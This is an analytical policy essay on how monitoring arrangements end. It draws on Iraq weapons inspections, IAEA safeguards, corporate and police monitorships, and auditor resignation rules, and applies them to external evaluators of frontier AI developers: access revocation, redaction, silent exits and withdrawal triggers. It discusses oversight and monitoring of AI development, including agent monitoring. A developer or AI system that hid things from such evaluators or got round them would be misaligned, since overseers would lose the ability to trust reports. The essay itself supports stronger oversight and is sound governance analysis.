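Iraq did much to create that bind itself. It hid the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions to end while keeping the ability to rebuild the weapons. A test that satisfied both the United States and a government with that aim would have been hard to design.

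#### The problem of proving that nothing remains

UNSCOM tried to account for Iraq's weapons as an auditor would, by drawing up a "material balance":

weapons remaining = weapons made or imported − weapons used − weapons destroyed

UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many other weapons in 1991, and with them much of the evidence that could have cleared it.

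An error in any part of the sum could also make it seem that weapons were missing when they might not exist. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi air force document on the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it back. After Iraq handed it over, Hans Blix, who led the later inspections, told the Council in January 2003 that it showed Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, not the 19,500 it had declared. The number of bombs unaccounted for therefore rose by 6,500, although nobody had found any of them. They might have been hidden, destroyed without a record or miscounted during the war.

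A panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim examined this problem for the Council. In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, Amorim (1999) reported that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove that a whole country has no easily hidden weapons, and that how much to accept is "a policy judgement". The panel also mentioned a possible impasse and said the investigations had yielded less and less in recent years.

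The panel proposed investigating the remaining questions as part of long-term monitoring. UNSCOM had designed its monitoring on the assumption that Iraq would first make a full disclosure, but Iraq never did. Under the new plan, inspections would be more intrusive where more questions remained, and Iraq could make them less intrusive by resolving those questions. This was an improvement because inspectors would no longer have to choose between certifying Iraq and treating the whole task as unfinished.

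#### The departures of 1998

Iraq had long resisted inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and in February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special rules for eight "presidential sites". Annan's *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) set out the deal, which required senior diplomats to accompany the inspectors. The detailed procedures in his *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) let the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decide whether and when to enter. But Iraq would receive notice of each visit, and the team had to consider any Iraqi objection to entering a particular building. These concessions were small, but they showed Iraq that it could bargain over access that the Security Council had called unconditional.

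Iraq halted UNSCOM's disarmament inspections in August. On 31 October it also stopped UNSCOM's monitoring, after learning that a promised review of its compliance would not automatically lead to sanctions being lifted, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. UNSCOM's staff left on 11 November and returned six days later, after Iraq backed down under threat of air strikes.

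On 15 December the two inspection bodies gave the Council different answers about whether Iraq was now cooperating, in reports included in Annan's *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998). The IAEA said it had received the cooperation it needed, but UNSCOM said Iraq had not cooperated fully. UNSCOM had asked for 12 sets of documents and received one, a 64-page set that did not seem to contain what it wanted. Iraqi officials had blocked the inspection of a Ba'ath Party headquarters, and another building was empty when the inspectors arrived. Most routine monitoring visits, however, had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation.

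The IAEA and UNSCOM reports could both have been accurate. The IAEA already had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme and few questions left, while UNSCOM still needed documents that Iraq said did not exist. Annan offered the Security Council three options, including giving Iraq more time.

The Council was still discussing the reports on 16 December when American and British air strikes began. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999) explains that UNSCOM had removed its staff that day for their safety. Formally the monitor withdrew, but it left because two members of the Council, which had appointed it, were about to bomb the country. Arms Control Today reported that the United States and Britain had ordered the attack on 13 December, anticipating a negative report.

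Iraq declared that the inspectors would never return. Within weeks, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A host that suspects its monitor of working for someone else has a good excuse to refuse it access. Amorim's panel recommended that inspectors receive intelligence from governments but give none back, and that nobody use the monitoring for other purposes.

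#### A better test and a war

A year after the strikes, the Council tried to set clearer exit conditions. Its resolution, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. Once in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA would each list the key remaining disarmament tasks, with "clearly defined and precise" requirements for Iraq on each one. If Iraq cooperated for 120 days once the new monitoring system was running, the Council intended to suspend most civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time. The sanctions would return on the fifth working day after a report that Iraq had stopped cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise.

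The resolution improved on paragraph 22 because Iraq could earn sanctions relief in stages and lose it again. But it did not define the "key remaining disarmament tasks" or "cooperated in all respects". Three permanent members of the Council abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors for almost three years.

Iraq let inspectors in only after the UN Security Council threatened "serious consequences" in resolution 1441 in November 2002. The resolution, whose full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), gave inspectors some of the strongest access rights any monitor has had, including private interviews inside or outside Iraq and the power to freeze all movement around a site. It also ended the special treatment of presidential sites.

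From 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007). It found a few undeclared empty chemical warheads from before 1990, but no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes. The inspectors left because an invasion was about to begin. UNMOVIC gave the Council its list of key remaining tasks on 19 March, two days after the inspectors left, and the 120-day period never started.

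The inspectors' negative finding turned out to be right, since the Iraq Survey Group also found no significant stockpile. But the finding did not end the inspections or the sanctions. The UN Security Council lifted most sanctions in May 2003 because Iraq's government had fallen.

UNMOVIC kept its mandate for four more years without being able to work in Iraq. When the Security Council ended the mandate in June 2007, Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's acting head, warned that members would have to decide whether to accept a "residue of uncertainty". UNMOVIC had lost track of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses. Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never certified that the case should close. South Africa voted in favour but thought the decision should have rested on a UN assessment.

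Russia had a point about procedure, but inspectors probably could not have certified a country they could not safely enter. *Verifying Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) draws lessons from nuclear inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, including that even successful denuclearisation may not win universal acceptance.

### Nuclear safeguards

In most countries, IAEA inspections have no planned end. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections, known as safeguards, for as long as they remain members. The IAEA's task is to detect in time if a state diverts enough nuclear material for a bomb. It sets this "significant quantity" at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

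Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, routine inspections take place at agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. Inspectors check the operator's accounts, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material between visits. This helps protect commercial secrets, because inspectors don't need to see the whole plant. But they learn little about plants the state has never declared. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre and confirmed that its declared material was in place, while Iraq ran part of its secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same centre.

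The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which about 140 states have since brought into force. These states must declare much more, including uranium mines and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take swabs, which may reveal traces of undeclared work. A state may cover equipment or restrict a route to protect secrets, but it must still let the inspectors answer their question.

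#### Fewer inspections without an end

For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign that the state diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Reaching this conclusion for the first time can take years. Japan's Additional Protocol came into force in December 1999, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for Japan in 2004. It now draws the conclusion for more than 70 states.

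Once the IAEA has drawn the conclusion for a state, it carries out fewer routine inspections there. For example, it can wait up to a year between checks on spent fuel that it would otherwise check every three months, and it can replace some scheduled visits with random ones at short notice. The IAEA can check less often because it has better evidence that the state has no hidden plant for turning spent fuel into bomb material. Without such a plant, the state would need much longer to make use of any spent fuel that went missing.

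The IAEA has to renew its conclusion about a state every year, so it can restore frequent inspections without admitting that it closed a case too early. Annual renewal also gives the state a continuing reason to cooperate, and the inspectors never have to claim that nothing could go wrong in future.

In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. The IAEA investigated, its board expressed serious concern, and in 2008 the Agency drew the "broader conclusion" that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The quantities were tiny and South Korea had powerful allies, so its case differs greatly from Iraq's. Still, South Korea's government, unlike Iraq's, could see how an embarrassing admission might lead to lighter inspection.

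IAEA monitoring depends on continuous access. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors who return after such a gap can count the centrifuges they find but can't easily tell how many Iran made while they were away.

### Company monitorships

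Corporate monitors usually leave on a date that a court or prosecutor set at the start. This keeps them from searching endlessly for certainty, but the date can arrive before the company has fixed the problem.

#### Apple

In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. That autumn she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, as Apple's monitor for two years. He was to assess Apple's policies and training on competition law and recommend improvements. His mandate did not include looking for new conspiracies.

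Apple and Bromwich were soon in dispute. Bromwich asked to meet directors and senior executives within weeks, but Apple argued the review should wait until it had written its new policies. Apple also objected to Bromwich's rate of $1,100 an hour and to a first bill of about $138,000 for roughly two weeks' work. It accused Bromwich of running a roving investigation and asked the courts to end the monitorship.

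Cote refused. In February 2014 an appeals court let the work continue, on the understanding that Bromwich could demand only documents relevant to the assigned task and interview staff only on related subjects. In 2015 the same court upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich, but criticised Bromwich for submitting evidence on the government's side of the dispute. Having to defend access in court can easily make a monitor look like a party to the case.

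Apple's monitorship ended on schedule in October 2015. The Justice Department advised against an extension because Apple had greatly improved its policies and training, even though the company had never formed a cooperative relationship with Bromwich, the monitor. The narrow mandate probably helped, because a monitor can establish whether a company trains its executives in competition law even if the company is hostile. Establishing whether those executives would refuse the next illegal deal would be much harder.

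#### HSBC

In December 2012 HSBC admitted that weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through the bank, and that it had broken American sanctions. It paid $1.9 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges if it kept its promises. Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, began work as monitor in July 2013. His mandate was to examine the bank's controls on money laundering and sanctions worldwide.

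Early in 2017, HSBC told its shareholders that Cherkasky, its monitor, had significant concerns about the pace of its progress and doubted that it was on track to meet its obligations by the end of the year. The deferred prosecution agreement still expired in December, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Cherkasky continued to monitor HSBC for British and American bank regulators.

Outsiders could not judge whether prosecutors had been right to let the agreement lapse, because the monitor's reports were secret. A trial judge had ordered the release of one report with redactions, at the request of an HSBC customer, but an appeals court reversed the order in July 2017. In December 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for failings in the systems it used to detect suspicious payments. The failings lasted from 2010 to March 2018, a period that included the whole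 term of the agreement. A major control system could therefore still be inadequate when the agreement expired, but this doesn't prove that the monitor achieved little, since HSBC's controls might have been worse without one.

#### The Justice Department's 2025 policy

American policy has since moved towards fewer and shorter monitorships. In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors in a memo to impose a monitor only if the benefits outweigh the costs. He told them to consider the risk that the crime will recur, whether a regulator already oversees the company, and how well the company can test its own controls.

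The memo requires a cap on the monitor's hourly rates and an approved budget for each stage of the work. The monitor, company and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year, where the company can argue that the monitor has exceeded the mandate. A second memo from the same day limits most corporate settlements to three years. Prosecutors should also consider ending them early if, for instance, the company's risks have fallen sharply or its compliance programme has matured. The division reviewed its existing monitorships and ended some early.

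Controlling costs is a fair aim, because a monitor who bills by the hour has some reason to find more work. Ending a monitorship early can also reward a company that reforms quickly. But a company's risk may seem lower only because the monitor has not looked in the right place. Prosecutors who end a monitorship early should therefore publish the evidence for their decision, which the memos do not require.

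### Police consent decrees

A 1994 law lets the US Justice Department sue a police force over a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The judge usually appoints a monitor, who can read internal files, watch body-camera footage, interview officers and visit stations.

To end a consent decree, a police force must usually show "full and effective compliance", often sustained for two years. It has to write a new policy, train officers in it, and then show that they follow it in practice. The waiting period guards against a brief effort to impress the judge. But a single scandal can restart it, and further scandals are always possible in a large force.

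#### Oakland

Monitorships can take a long time to end, as police oversight in Oakland, California, shows. It came from a private lawsuit over a group of officers, known as the Riders, whom residents accused of beating people and planting evidence. In 2003 the city agreed to about fifty reforms and expected to finish them in five years.

It missed that deadline and later ones. In 2016, when the force was close to full compliance, a scandal broke over officers' sexual exploitation of a teenager. In 2022 Judge William Orrick found the force in substantial compliance and began a one-year trial period. Before it ended, investigators hired by the city reported that the force had mishandled misconduct cases against a sergeant. The mayor fired the police chief and Orrick extended the oversight, which was still in place in 2025, more than 22 years after the settlement.

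Critics in Oakland have argued that the monitor, whom the city pays, has a financial interest in never finishing. That incentive is real, but the 2016 and 2023 findings concerned serious failures in the police force. By 2025 the unfinished tasks were mainly about investigating complaints and disciplining officers consistently. These are central to the settlement, because a force that can't investigate its own officers will have trouble staying reformed after the monitor leaves. It would have been better to release Oakland formally from the tasks it had finished long before and spend the monitor's time on complaints and discipline.

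#### The 2021 reforms and the 2025 dismissals

Attorney General Merrick Garland addressed several of these complaints in September 2021. New decrees would cap the monitor's fees and bar lead monitors from holding more than one such post at a time. Monitors would serve fixed terms, which a judge could renew after reviewing their performance. After five years the court would hold a hearing on whether to end the decree. The hearing was a sensible compromise between a fixed end date and an open-ended test, because the decree could continue if someone explained why it should.

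A court can end oversight in stages, as it did with Seattle's police consent decree, which began in 2012. In 2023, Judge James Robart released the city from most of the decree but kept oversight of discipline and crowd control, where the 2020 protests had exposed serious problems. He ended that remaining oversight in September 2025.

In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to dismiss its policing cases against Louisville and Minneapolis, and withdrew its findings of misconduct against several other police forces. Both cities had agreed to consent decrees, but judges had not yet approved them, so the monitors never started work. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the department's Civil Rights Division, argued that such decrees take control of policing away from local communities and that the cases were based on weak evidence. A judge dismissed the Minneapolis case within a week.

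The federal government had stopped asking for oversight, so the dismissals don't show whether the two police forces had improved. Minneapolis remained under oversight because a different authority, Minnesota's human rights department, had also required it, through a separate settlement with its own independent evaluator.

### Do the gains last after a monitor leaves?

The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from policing. *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?* (Robert Davis and colleagues, Vera Institute of Justice, 2005) examined Pittsburgh, which had the first federal police decree. A judge released the police bureau from the decree in 2002, after about five years, and the study found most of the reforms still in place more than a year later. *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Joshua Chanin, 2015) followed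 several forces for longer and found that some kept their gains better than others.

A 2015 investigation by the *Washington Post* and *Frontline* found similarly mixed results. Of the ten police departments with enough data to compare, five used force more often during and after their federal agreements, while in the other five the use of force fell or stayed level. Departments under a monitor tend to record incidents more carefully, so a rise could reflect either more use of force or more honest reporting.

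Other studies have used outcomes that the police don't record themselves. Zachary Powell and colleagues (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and Reduction in Civil Rights Litigation*, compared lawsuits in 23 jurisdictions before and after federal intervention, and found roughly a quarter to a third fewer afterwards. Li Sian Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, found 29% fewer killings by police where a decree came with a court-appointed monitor, but no clear fall after federal investigations alone. These results are some evidence that monitors help, but both studies mainly measure whether intervention works and are less informative about the years after the monitor leaves.

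There is even less evidence about companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its corporate settlements worked. Veronica Root Martinez argues in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public still learns too little about the results of monitorships. In 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that 10% to 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That figure doesn't separate companies that had monitors from those that didn't. A simple comparison of the two groups would also make monitors look less useful than they are, because prosecutors tend to impose them on the worst offenders.

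A court could learn more by sending a small team back two years after a monitor leaves, to repeat the monitor's tests with the same access. Few settlements provide for this, perhaps because everyone involved wants the process to end.

### Patterns in how monitoring ends

The table compares how long each arrangement was meant to last with what happened.

| Arrangement | Expected length | Actual length | How it ended |
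|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Months for disarmament, with open-ended monitoring | 1991 to 2007 | A Security Council vote, without the inspectors' certification |
| Nuclear safeguards | As long as a state stays in the treaty | Continuing | It doesn't end, but inspections can become less frequent |
| Apple | 2 years | 2 years | Expiry, after prosecutors reported improvement |
| HSBC | Until the agreement's end in December 2017 | 2013 to 2017 | Expiry, though the monitor's work continued for bank regulators |
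| Seattle police | About 5 years | 13 years | A judge's finding of compliance, in stages |
| Oakland police | 5 years | More than 22 years by 2025 | Not over in 2025 |

Arrangements with a fixed end date ended on time, but HSBC's ended before the work was finished. Those whose end depended on a test of results lasted far longer than planned. IAEA safeguards largely avoid the choice between a date and a test because the agency can reduce its inspections without declaring the task complete.

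No monitor in these cases decided alone when to stop. This makes sense because a monitor may want to keep its fees or fear blame for what happens after it leaves. But the arrangement also lets the authority that appointed the monitor end or ignore the work for its own reasons, as happened in Iraq in 2003 and Minneapolis in 2025.

A reward for compliance helps only if those under inspection expect to receive it. Apple knew that its monitorship would probably end after two years, and South Korea could see that other states had earned lighter inspections. Iraq, by contrast, had good reason to doubt that anything it disclosed would end the sanctions.

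#### How far the comparisons hold for AI

Iraq is the most useful comparison for a monitor that has to show that a developer has no secret model or training run. That task may be even harder with software, because a missile takes up space and leaves wreckage, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original unchanged. A material balance would therefore not work. But a developer's computers keep detailed logs, and no AI company under a voluntary agreement has so far treated its evaluators as Saddam's government treated UNSCOM.

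Nuclear safeguards depend on stable physical facts. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1970, so the IAEA can calculate how long it can safely wait between inspections. Nobody can do this reliably for AI, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. The IAEA's distinction between declared and undeclared activity still applies, since a monitor might verify every system on a developer's list and know nothing about one the developer left off.

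Company monitorships are probably the closest match in legal form, and they are a good guide to disputes over fees, interviews and scope. They are less helpful on duration, because controls on AI models can become obsolete much sooner than controls at banks. The basic methods of money laundering change slowly enough that a bank's control will usually still be relevant three years after it was designed.

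The police test of two years' sustained compliance has the same weakness. An officer's use of force in the second year is much like one in the first, so a steady record is some evidence of future conduct. An AI developer with a clean record for two years might have earned most of it with models it no longer uses. The police cases are more informative about practices that don't depend on the technology, such as investigating complaints honestly and letting staff report problems without losing their jobs. Oakland's police department spent longest on problems of this kind.

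## What should happen when a monitor leaves or loses access?

The public accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with evaluators don't cover what would happen if either company ended an evaluator's access. Other monitors' experience suggests that the question will come up. UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 with their work unfinished, and Apple asked the courts to end its monitorship months after it began. A developer with a voluntary agreement could end access without going to court, for example by deactivating the evaluators' laptops.

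### When the developer ends the arrangement

A developer sometimes has to cut off access at once, for instance when an evaluator's account starts copying files at night. Charnock and colleagues list access-revocation terms among the security measures an agreement could contain, and a sensible monitor would accept them. But the developer shouldn't be able to use these terms to end an investigation. The mandate could let the developer suspend any person or device immediately, as long as it gives the monitor a written reason within two working days and accepts a replacement. Ending the monitoring organisation's entire mandate would require a separate decision by the board.

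The distinction matters because outsiders find it very hard to check an accusation of mishandling secrets. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, one of them, Mikita Balesni, worried that the company would use the firings as an excuse to cut off METR, KJZZ reported. It did not, and about five weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR. But if OpenAI had cut METR off under terms that let a developer end the whole arrangement on security grounds, METR would have had little basis for contesting the decision.

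Letting a monitor's contract lapse draws less attention than revoking its access. For example, OpenAI's second assessment with METR depends on the two agreeing on its scope. If they never agree, the assessment won't happen, and OpenAI won't have had to dismiss METR. Bak-Coleman illustrates the resulting pressure with an invented evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will mean no invitation to the next evaluation. Longer contracts would make renewal decisions less frequent. A mandate could also require both sides to say, when a term ends, whether they had offered to renew it. The developer could still decline, but it could not so easily describe a refusal as the natural end of the work.

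#### Leaving before the findings appear

METR states in the summary of the Frontier Risk Report that it gave developers "the option to exit silently" at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. By then, METR had prepared a private report for each developer, so a developer could have read METR's assessment and left without the public ever learning that it had taken part.

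The four companies in the report all stayed to the end. Under these terms, readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and dropped out, though nothing suggests that one did. METR says it offered the silent exit because its work relies on good relations with companies, and that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder exit clause, under which a developer could block an assessment's findings but the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. They argue that this could attract hesitant companies but would also let a developer keep adverse findings from the public.

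Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments, half of them unfavourable, and developers block the reports on half of the unfavourable ones. The public would then see 75 reports, of which 50, or two-thirds, are favourable. If the dates of all 100 assessments are public, readers at least know that 25 reports are missing and which companies they concern. If evaluators exit silently, readers see only the 75 reports and could easily conclude that the industry is doing better than it is.

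Charnock and colleagues leave the exit clause out of their final recommendations and call for guarantees that developers cannot block publication. The simplest guarantee is a clause that preserves the monitor's right to publish after the contract ends. A developer that cancelled after reading an unfavorable draft would gain nothing, because the monitor could still publish its findings up to that date, subject to the usual redactions. A silent exit is defensible in a first pilot with nervous participants, but it's hard to defend in METR's next round, now that four companies have seen what the process involves.

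### Should the monitor stay or leave?

A monitor that has lost access to something important can stay or leave, and neither option is attractive. If it stays, the company can keep truthfully telling customers and legislators that independent evaluators work in its offices. Far more people would hear that claim than would read the caveats in the evaluators' report. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An ineffective review could be worse than none if it persuaded a legislature that it didn't need to require an effective one.

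If the monitor leaves, whatever scrutiny it still provided ends. Its staff will not be there for the next incident, and the company may replace them with someone more accommodating. The public would also lose ordinary repairs like those METR prompted at Anthropic in March, which a monitor can prompt without having everything it wants.

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", a formal statement that they can't say whether the accounts are right. A monitor could do the same for one question and continue working on the others instead of leaving. If the company withheld the logs of one computing cluster, the monitor would report that it had no opinion on agent monitoring there. This should be enough for most disputes over access.

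The monitor should be prepared to leave altogether when the problem affects its other conclusions too. A company that has doctored one set of logs may have doctored the rest. If it has punished an engineer for talking, other engineers may be leaving things out, and the monitor's own interviews may be putting them at risk.

### Withdrawal triggers

The parties should agree before work begins on what will trigger the monitor's exit process, because a monitor in the middle of a dispute has strong reasons to put off acting. It has spent months learning the company's systems, it may hope for another contract, and it may think the next meeting will settle the dispute. If the triggers are already agreed, the monitor can cite a clause without accusing anyone of bad faith. A trigger should start a formal process that gives the company a chance to fix the problem, since a rule that forced the monitor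 out at the first breach would end the monitoring even over breaches the company could have corrected.

| Trigger | What would establish it | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses a right listed in the mandate | It rejects a written request, or leaves it unanswered for ten working days | It declines extra access that the mandate never promised |
| The developer retaliates against staff who talk to the monitor | An independent reviewer finds that contact with the monitor contributed to a dismissal, demotion or transfer | It dismisses someone for selling secrets to a competitor |
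| A redaction changes a conclusion | The monitor could not honestly put its name to the redacted version | It removes a technical detail and the conclusion still stands |
| The developer tampers with evidence | It knowingly supplies false records, or alters or deletes relevant ones | It makes an honest mistake and corrects it |
| The developer threatens the monitor | It threatens to sue, or to cut agreed funding, over good-faith work | It disputes a finding in public |

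The last row is based on a demand in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can rely on even when their findings are unflattering.

Retaliation is the hardest trigger to apply. The Associated Press reported that after the October dismissals at OpenAI, the company and the researchers disagreed about the reasons, and that contact with METR was part of the dispute. A monitor has no way to settle such a dispute and would be a party to it. It would be better to have the question decided by a reviewer both sides had named beforehand, such as a retired judge. If the company dismissed an employee who had spoken to the monitor in the previous six months, it would have to show the reviewer its reasons within ten days. The reviewer could keep the details private and publish only whether the contact had played a part.

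Recent cases show where the redaction trigger would apply. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's November assessment, but METR could still state its main conclusions and list much of what was missing, so it would have had no reason to withdraw. METR and Redwood Research were in a weaker position after testing OpenAI's agent monitoring, because their agreement barred them from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted. A monitor under such terms might be unable to warn readers that a deletion had changed the overall impression a report gives, and in that case it should refuse to sign.

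Triggers protect only terms already in the mandate. Transluce agreed not to publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, so OpenAI would not be breaking a promise if it enforced that restriction. UA.News reported that Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information on several grounds. Apollo could therefore call a refusal a breach only if it could show that the stated ground was false.

If a company merely ignores the monitor's recommendations, the monitor should stay, take the matter up the escalation ladder and publish a list of the unresolved problems. Leaving would spare the company the embarrassment of a public list that grows every quarter.

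### How auditors leave

When a listed company's auditor resigns, declines to stand for re-election or is dismissed, American securities law requires the company to report this within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a public notice filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company must say which of these happened and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change. It must also describe any disagreements during the previous two financial years that the auditor would have mentioned in its report had they not been resolved. Finally, it must ask the auditor for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees with this account, and publish the letter.

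The letter is the cleverest part of the rule, because a company that gives a false account of the auditor's departure must also publish the auditor's contradiction. However, the rule leaves a gap by requiring a company to disclose disagreements with the auditor and certain warnings from it, but not a general reason for the change.

The server maker Super Micro Computer made such a filing on 30 October 2024, six days after Ernst & Young resigned as its auditor. The company disclosed that Ernst & Young was no longer willing to rely on representations by its management and audit committee. Super Micro's shares fell by about a third that day. A special committee of the board later reported that it had found no misconduct, and a new auditor took over. Investors could weigh the auditor's statement against the committee's finding, which they could hardly have done if the company had announced only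 that it was changing auditors.

Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has failed to take proper remedial action, and that failure is serious enough to justify a changed audit report or a resignation. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive in that time, the auditor must give its report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report says.

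Auditors rarely use the procedure. The Government Accountability Office found about 30 such reports in roughly the first seven years. Perhaps boards usually act before a report is required, or auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that would require one. For AI monitors, the most useful idea in Section 10A is that leaving doesn't end the duty to warn. Under a similar rule, a monitor that discovered an imminent danger and resigned in protest would still have to tell the body named in its mandate.

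Britain puts the duty to explain on the auditor. Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, the departing auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must always send the company a statement of its reasons. Auditors of other companies can skip the statement in some routine cases. The statement must include anything connected with the departure that the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors should know. The company has 14 days to circulate the statement or ask a court to block it, which the court can do if the auditor is using it to secure "needless publicity for defamatory matter". Unless the court blocks it, the auditor also sends a copy to the public register.

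The British rule would suit AI monitors better than the American one, because under it the monitor writes the first account. The court procedure is also worth copying. A developer might have a good reason to keep part of a statement secret, such as an unpatched security weakness. The developer should have to persuade someone neutral of that reason within a fixed time, and if it fails, the statement should be released.

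### The Red Cross and election observers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) resembles an evaluator with a voluntary agreement more closely than an auditor does, because it usually needs a government's consent to visit detainees, while auditors can rely on a statute. It asks for the same basic conditions everywhere. Its delegates must be able to see all detainees within its remit, enter all the places where the authorities hold them, talk in private with detainees of their choice, and come back as often as they think necessary. In return, it normally reports its findings only to the authorities.

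The ICRC has also published the conditions under which it may break that silence. The violations must be major and repeated, or likely to recur. Its delegates must have witnessed them, or reliable and verifiable sources must have established them. Confidential representations must have failed, and publicity must be in the interest of the people affected. The situation in Myanmar met these conditions in 2007. The government had insisted that members of an organisation close to it accompany the delegates, which ruled out private interviews, and the ICRC had stopped its prison visits. That June, the ICRC's president publicly condemned the government's conduct. The visits did not resume until 2013.

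That delay shows what a monitor can lose by withdrawing. Still, accompanied visits would have helped the government claim it was behaving well, and the ICRC would have learned very little. Embedded evaluators could follow the ICRC in asking every host for the same conditions, so that a company has no reason to feel singled out when they refuse to waive one. They should be more cautious about copying its confidentiality, because the ICRC stays quiet to protect its access to people who may have no other visitor, whereas an AI monitor works largely for readers outside the company.

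A government may invite election observers mainly to make a rigged vote look respectable. The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which observer organisations endorsed at the United Nations in 2005, says they should not send a mission where people are likely to read its presence as legitimising a clearly undemocratic process. If a mission does end up in that position, it should say publicly that its presence does not imply approval. The declaration also requires certain guarantees before a mission goes, including unimpeded access to every stage of the election and freedom to issue public statements.

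In May 2000, for example, observers from the Organization of American States withdrew from observing Peru's presidential run-off over a technical question. They wanted the vote postponed so that they could properly check the software that would count it, and the electoral authorities refused. The mission announced its reasons for withdrawing, and President Alberto Fujimori won the vote after his opponent boycotted it. The withdrawal didn't stop the election, but it prevented Fujimori from citing the observers' presence as approval, and the mission's statement made clear which request the authorities had refused.

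### Why the reasons must be public

A monitor's departure is evidence about the developer, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether outsiders know the reasons. Suppose 1,000 developers have monitors, and 10% of those developers are concealing a serious problem. Monitors leave 60% of the developers that are concealing a problem and 10% of the others, where they leave for ordinary reasons such as a lack of staff or money.

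So 60 monitors leave developers that are concealing something, and 90 leave developers that are not. Someone who hears only that a monitor has left should put the chance of concealment at 60 in 150:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40%

Now suppose that monitors publish their reasons when they leave for a harmless one, so that only 2% of the developers with nothing to hide see an unexplained departure. That leaves 18 unexplained departures from these developers, against the same 60 from the rest:

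(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 77%

These figures are invented, since nobody has data on how often AI monitors leave or why. But the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If monitors who leave for harmless reasons explain why, an unexplained departure becomes a much stronger warning.

The second calculation assumes that a concealing developer never gets away with a harmless explanation, but some would. If 15 of the 60 departures came with a false explanation, the chance of concealment would fall to 71% after an unexplained departure and would be about 17% after an explained one. An explanation would still remove most of the suspicion, although the developer would be under slightly more suspicion than if its monitor had never left. The possibility of false explanations is one reason to have both sides sign the account or publish their differences, as the American rule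 requires for auditors.

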